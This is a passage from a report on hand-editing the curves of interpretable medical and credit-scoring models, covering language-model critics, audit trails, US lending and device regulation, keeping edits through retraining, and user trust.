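Mitchell and colleagues also recommend keeping edits general, because too much fine-tuning had harmed their storm-cloud model. They advise making no major change because of a single image, looking at a wide variety of images after each edit, including the best and worst results, and consulting scientists who know the subject. They give no figures for the damage, but the advice makes sense. Drawing a stretch of 20 bins freehand involves 20 choices, each of which can follow noise, whereas making the same stretch monotone involves one choice and lets the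 data determine the scores.

Looking at the original cases is also a good way to test an explanation. Mitchell's team gave up their first explanation for the spike in the brightness curve after checking the training images.

### Language models as critics

A language model can comment on every curve without tiring, and it has no stake in the result. Bordt, Lengerich and colleagues converted the curves of GAMs into text and gave them to GPT-4 in *Data Science with LLMs and Interpretable Models* (2024). GPT-4 read 64 of 75 values correctly and found the largest jump in 27 of 31 curves. In the pneumonia model, it pointed out that the risk of death fell at very high levels of creatinine, a sign of poor kidney function. It suggested that such patients might be too few or might have received more aggressive care.

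A clinician rated this answer as accurate and potentially useful. However, the two explanations would fit almost any unexpected dip in a medical model, and they call for different corrections. A critic that always offers a plausible explanation could encourage the habit Hegselmann's team noticed in itself. Bordt and colleagues say human experts must verify such answers.

Much stronger language models are now available, and Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, tested one, GPT-6 Astra, on a task with known answers. They trained eight models, including two EBMs, on data from a large stroke trial. They also made 24 faulty copies, for example by reversing the effect of a known risk factor or adding an implausible step. GPT-6 Astra audited each of the 32 models three times. It couldn't see the curves, but it could run calculations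 and get the audited model's prediction for any patient it made up.

The language model found the planted fault in 69 of 72 runs, and listed it first in all but one of those. The researchers' script for detecting these kinds of fault found all 24. The language model also reported an average of 22.5 other problems per run for the EBMs, compared with 1.5 for logistic regression. An EBM's curves are made up of steps, so a critic looking for abrupt changes will find many.

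The researchers could check 1,089 reports, and 60% of these failed a test the researchers had set in advance. Most of the failed reports described something real but small, and 15% of the 1,089 described something the researchers could not find in the model. An editor who corrected everything on the list would make dozens of small changes, much like the planners' least successful adjustments.

The language model's claims about patients were less reliable than its claims about models. It listed 601 unexpected relationships in the eight unaltered models, but only 11% of them held in patients who joined the trial later, compared with 6% for random pairs of features. When the researchers first discarded every relationship that failed a check on the training data, 33% of the rest held. A simple statistical search did about as well, at 30%. An unexpected curve therefore needs the same evidence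 whether a language model or a physician rates it as plausible.

A program can do some of the checking before a person sees the list. *Know When the Equation Is Wrong* (2026) describes a language-model critic for fitted equations. The critic receives computed diagnostics, such as which coefficients are statistically weak, because language models reason poorly over tables of numbers. That system used Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-4o, which are much weaker than current models, but the same approach would suit shape functions. Software could report how many patients fall within a dip, how wide the error bars are and whether the dip reappears when the model is retrained on other samples. The language model could then suggest possible causes and which records to check.

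## Justifying a change and keeping it up

Someone who corrects a curve may later have to defend the change to an auditor, a regulator or a customer, and a colleague may have to maintain it. They all need to know who made the change, what justified it, and how to repeat it.

### What each method leaves on record

GAM Changer's history panel keeps a note on each edit but not the editor's name. One data scientist in the study by Wang and colleagues added a name at the end of each note, as their company does for changes to code. Another thought the history would help with documentation for the company's auditors.

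| Method | Who made the change | On what ground | What another person needs to repeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct edit in GAM Changer | Unknown unless the editor adds a name | In the note, if the editor explains the reason | The original model and the saved file |
| Direct edit in code | Whoever saved the script, if anyone did | Only in comments | The original model and the script |
| Retraining | Whoever changed the training script | Often missing | The data, the script and the same software version |
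| Constrained refitting | Whoever added the condition | The belief is explicit, but not the evidence for it | The same as for retraining |

Retraining is easy to repeat but can be hard to justify afterwards. A developer who takes over a model may find that the training script leaves out a feature, perhaps because physicians distrusted its curve, a compliance team banned it, or a supplier stopped providing the data. The script looks the same in all three cases, so the developer may put the feature back without knowing why it was removed.

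### Explaining a refused loan

US lenders must tell a refused applicant the main reasons for the decision. Two of the data scientists who worked in finance said they had to remove counterintuitive patterns for this reason. One wanted a model that was "easier to explain in adverse action calls", in which refused applicants ask for an explanation.

In its official commentary, *Comment for 1002.9*, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) says that the reasons must be factors the lender actually scored, and that the lender may not leave out a main one. One accepted way to choose them is to pick the factors on which the applicant's score falls furthest below the average for all applicants. For an EBM, whose curves average zero, these are roughly the factors with the applicant's most negative scores.

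The loan model in Wang's study gave low scores to people with hardly any debt. Here are made-up scores for a refused applicant with a debt-to-income ratio of 1%:

| Factor | Original model | Low-debt scores raised by hand | Debt-to-income dropped and model retrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debt-to-income ratio | −0.40 | 0 | – |
| Length of credit history | −0.30 | −0.30 | −0.30 |
| Loan amount | −0.20 | −0.20 | −0.20 |
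| Number of open accounts | −0.10 | −0.10 | −0.35 |
| Total | −1.00 | −0.60 | −0.85 |

With the original model, the first reason on the notice is the debt-to-income ratio. The applicant will probably think they have too much debt and may pay off what little they owe, which would lower their score further. After the hand edit, the first reason is the length of their credit history. After retraining, it is the number of open accounts, because that feature has taken over part of the debt effect. The notice is accurate in all three cases because it lists the factors each model scored.

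The CFPB tells lenders to disclose the actual factor behind a decision even if the applicant can't see its connection with creditworthiness, and lenders don't have to explain how it counted against the applicant. A lender can therefore keep an odd curve and comply, but its staff will have to answer calls from confused applicants. The lender can't make decisions with the original curve and take the reasons it discloses from a tidier one.

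These duties were still in force in August 2026, although the CFPB has withdrawn some of its advice about them. In *Circular 2022-03* (2022), the CFPB reminded lenders that using a complex algorithm doesn't excuse them from giving specific reasons. It withdrew the circular in May 2025, according to Morgan Lewis' *CFPB Guidance Tracker Rescinded & Remaining*. A later rule took effect on 21 July 2026. None of the three changes listed in Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* concerns these notices, but one affects the reasons for correcting a curve. The regulation no longer lets anyone challenge a neutral factor merely because of its effect on a protected group, but it still forbids stand-ins designed or applied with the intention of favouring or disadvantaging such a group. The note attached to an edit could become evidence of that intention.

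### A legal limit on the age curve

For age, the law restricts the shape of the curve itself. Under the CFPB's *§ 1002.6 Rules concerning evaluation of applications*, a scoring system that gives points for age must give applicants aged 62 or over at least as many as the most favoured younger group. If a higher score means a better chance of repayment, the condition is

lowest score at 62 or over ≥ highest score below 62

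Suppose the curve peaks at 0.30 for people aged 50 and falls to 0.10 at 70. The lender can raise the score to 0.30 for everyone aged 62 or over, or make the whole curve increase with age, which changes more scores than the law requires. Either way, the age bins need a boundary at exactly 62. Leaving age out of the heat maps also seems wise, because they could otherwise lower some older applicants' scores.

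A lender may score age in this way only if its system is "empirically derived, demonstrably and statistically sound". The CFPB requires such a system to be based on data about creditworthy and non-creditworthy applicants, and the lender must develop, validate and periodically revalidate it using accepted statistical methods. The definition doesn't mention hand edits. An edit that enforces the age limit is very unlikely to disqualify a model, since the regulation requires that result. A lender that had redrawn most of the curves by hand would have a much weaker case that its system meets the definition.

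### Bank supervisors and medical regulators

US bank supervisors replaced their main guidance on models in April 2026. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which two other agencies issued jointly with it, covers ordinary statistical and machine learning models but not generative AI. The agencies describe good practice in terms that fit all the methods of correction:

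- Validators assess and document the main modelling choices, including "qualitative judgments".
- People with enough expertise, independence and standing in the bank challenge the model critically.
- Where a design relies substantially on expert judgment, the bank compares the model's outputs with real outcomes to test that judgment.
- If a bank customises a model it bought, it documents, justifies and evaluates the adjustments.

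When a model stops performing as expected, the agencies accept adjustments, overlays (corrections added to a model's output) and redevelopment as possible remedies. They don't rank retraining above changes by hand. The guidance is not binding and is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets. A bank that ignores it will not face supervisory criticism for that alone, although supervisors can still act on unsafe practices or violations of law. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), a notice from one of the other two agencies, also rescinds the agency's 1997 guidance on examining credit-scoring models and announces a forthcoming request for information on banks' use of AI.

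Outcomes are a better test of an expert's judgment for some edits than for others. If a lender raises the scores of people with little debt, it will approve more of them and learn whether they repay. But if it lowers a group's scores, it will refuse more of them and won't learn whether those people would have repaid. The asthma edit has a similar problem, since the hospital keeps admitting these patients and so doesn't learn how they would do without admission.

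Rules are firmer for medical devices, where a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness generally requires a new submission to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). A manufacturer can avoid repeated submissions by getting a plan for future changes authorised in advance. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends that the plan describe the intended changes, the methods for developing, validating and introducing them, and their likely impact. The December 2024 version explicitly included changes made by hand. Manufacturers must also document changes too small to need a submission.

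A plan to retrain every year by a fixed method is easy to write, but nobody can describe in advance how they will redraw a curve they haven't seen. A company selling something like the sepsis model could instead specify which operations physicians may use, the number of patients below which they may edit a section of a curve, and which tests the edited model must pass. It is unclear whether the FDA would accept a plan that leaves this much to later judgment.

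### What happens to edits at the next retraining

An EBM starts every training run with flat curves, so retraining on new data discards all direct edits. There seems to be no published account of how organisations restore them. The closest example is the data scientist in Wang's study whose program automatically smoothed curves and made them monotone, since such a program can be rerun after retraining.

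An organisation can postpone the problem by adjusting only the model's constant when the overall rate of deaths or defaults changes. This keeps the edits, but it also keeps any curves that have gone out of date.

**Reapplying the edits as a script** takes little work, but the script can easily change scores for the wrong patients. Suppose the old age curve has cuts at 95, 98 and 100, and the script gives the fourth bin the third bin's score. If the new model adds a cut at 103, patients over 103 fall in a fifth bin and keep the drop in risk that the editor wanted to remove. The script should therefore refer to ages instead of bin numbers. Even then, a new bin might run from 99 to 102, and the script couldn't change the score for only the patients over 100 in that bin. Retraining with the old cut points avoids this.

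A change in the population can alter an edit's effect even if the bins stay the same. Suppose asthma lowers the score by d compared with no asthma, and a share q of patients have it. The scores average zero across patients, so they are −d(1 − q) with asthma and dq without. Setting the asthma score to zero still leaves patients with asthma dq below the others. With d = 0.25 and 10% of patients affected, that gap is 0.025. At a hospital where 40% have asthma, it is 0.10, so the same edit removes much less of the difference. Giving both groups the same score would remove the gap in both populations.

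**Storing the edits as constraints** avoids most problems with bins, because a condition such as "never decreasing" applies wherever the bin boundaries fall. But each refit can shift the blocked effect onto correlated features, by an amount that depends on the current population. In the earlier example, 70% of patients on the related drug and 10% of the others had asthma, and fixing the asthma score at zero and refitting gave the drug a score of −0.4. If doctors start prescribing the drug more widely and the 70% falls to 40%, refitting gives it a score of 0.2 − 1.0 × 0.3 = −0.1, even though the drug's own effect hasn't changed. With a direct edit, its score would be 0.2 both times.

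A constraint can also stay in place after the reason for it no longer applies. Someone who trains only the constrained model never sees the curve that the new data would have produced without the constraint, so they may not notice that the fault has gone or that the expert was wrong. Training an unconstrained model as well lets them see that curve. With a script that edits a finished model, the unedited version already provides this comparison, as long as someone saves it.

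**Reviewing every curve afresh** handles new bins and new patients best, but it takes time. The readmission team needed four hours for 85 functions. Three people doing that every month would spend 144 working hours a year. Different reviewers may also treat the same dip differently, so a lender could refuse an applicant in March and accept an identical one in April only because someone else reviewed the curve.

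I would expect a combination to work better than any of these alone, with a script that reapplies each edit and a person who checks those whose justification may have changed. How often to check depends on why the original curve was wrong:

- **Chance.** The edit should lapse once there are enough data. If several hundred more patients over 100 still have a lower risk, the script would be deleting a real finding.
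- **Faulty or outdated records.** The edit should last until the records improve. The readmission team was right to remove the curves for the old clotting test, but a model trained only on patients who had the new test may need those features again.
- **A true pattern that would do harm.** The edit has to return every time, as with asthma, for as long as the hospital's way of treating these patients stays the same.

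The note for each edit should include the reason for the edit and what would make it unnecessary. It should also be in plain text so that people can read it without GAM Changer, which already has trouble with newer versions of InterpretML.

### Whether people trust a model they can change

Letting people alter a model may affect whether they use it. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016, *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*) ran three studies in which participants had an incentive to forecast accurately and chose between their own forecasts and those of an imperfect algorithm. Participants were considerably more likely to choose the algorithm if they could modify its forecasts, and they performed better as a result. The preference held even when the researchers severely restricted the changes they could make.

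A newer study seems to point the other way. In *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust*, Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2026) asked people to correct a simulated system that drew boxes around objects in photographs. Those who adjusted the boxes trusted the system less and thought it less accurate than those who only marked its answers right or wrong. Telling people that the system was learning from their feedback made no significant difference. The loss of trust did not appear in two further experiments, in which participants adjusted a list of the words most relevant to a text's topic, which is partly a matter of opinion.

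The researchers attribute the contrast to whether the task has a right answer. That can't fully explain the difference from the forecasting studies, because forecasts also turn out right or wrong. But forecasters don't know the answer when they adjust a forecast, while a misplaced box is an obvious mistake, and correcting one after another draws attention to the system's failures. The forecasters' changes also took effect, whereas the object detector never improved.

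The two studies also measured different things. One recorded which forecasts people chose to use, and the other asked how much they trusted a system. Someone can think poorly of an algorithm and still prefer it to their own guesswork, especially if they can overrule its worst mistakes.

Editing a curve partly resembles both tasks. The physician sees one apparent fault after another, as with the boxes, but each correction takes effect at once and its accuracy is usually unknown, as with a forecast. One participant in Wang's study predicted that interactive editing would increase trust and acceptance, but nobody seems to have measured this for GAMs, either among editors or colleagues who receive the edited model.

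Trust is also a poor sign of whether a correction worked. The accuracy of Honeycutt's simulated systems never changed, yet people thought the object detector was getting worse and the text classifier was getting better.
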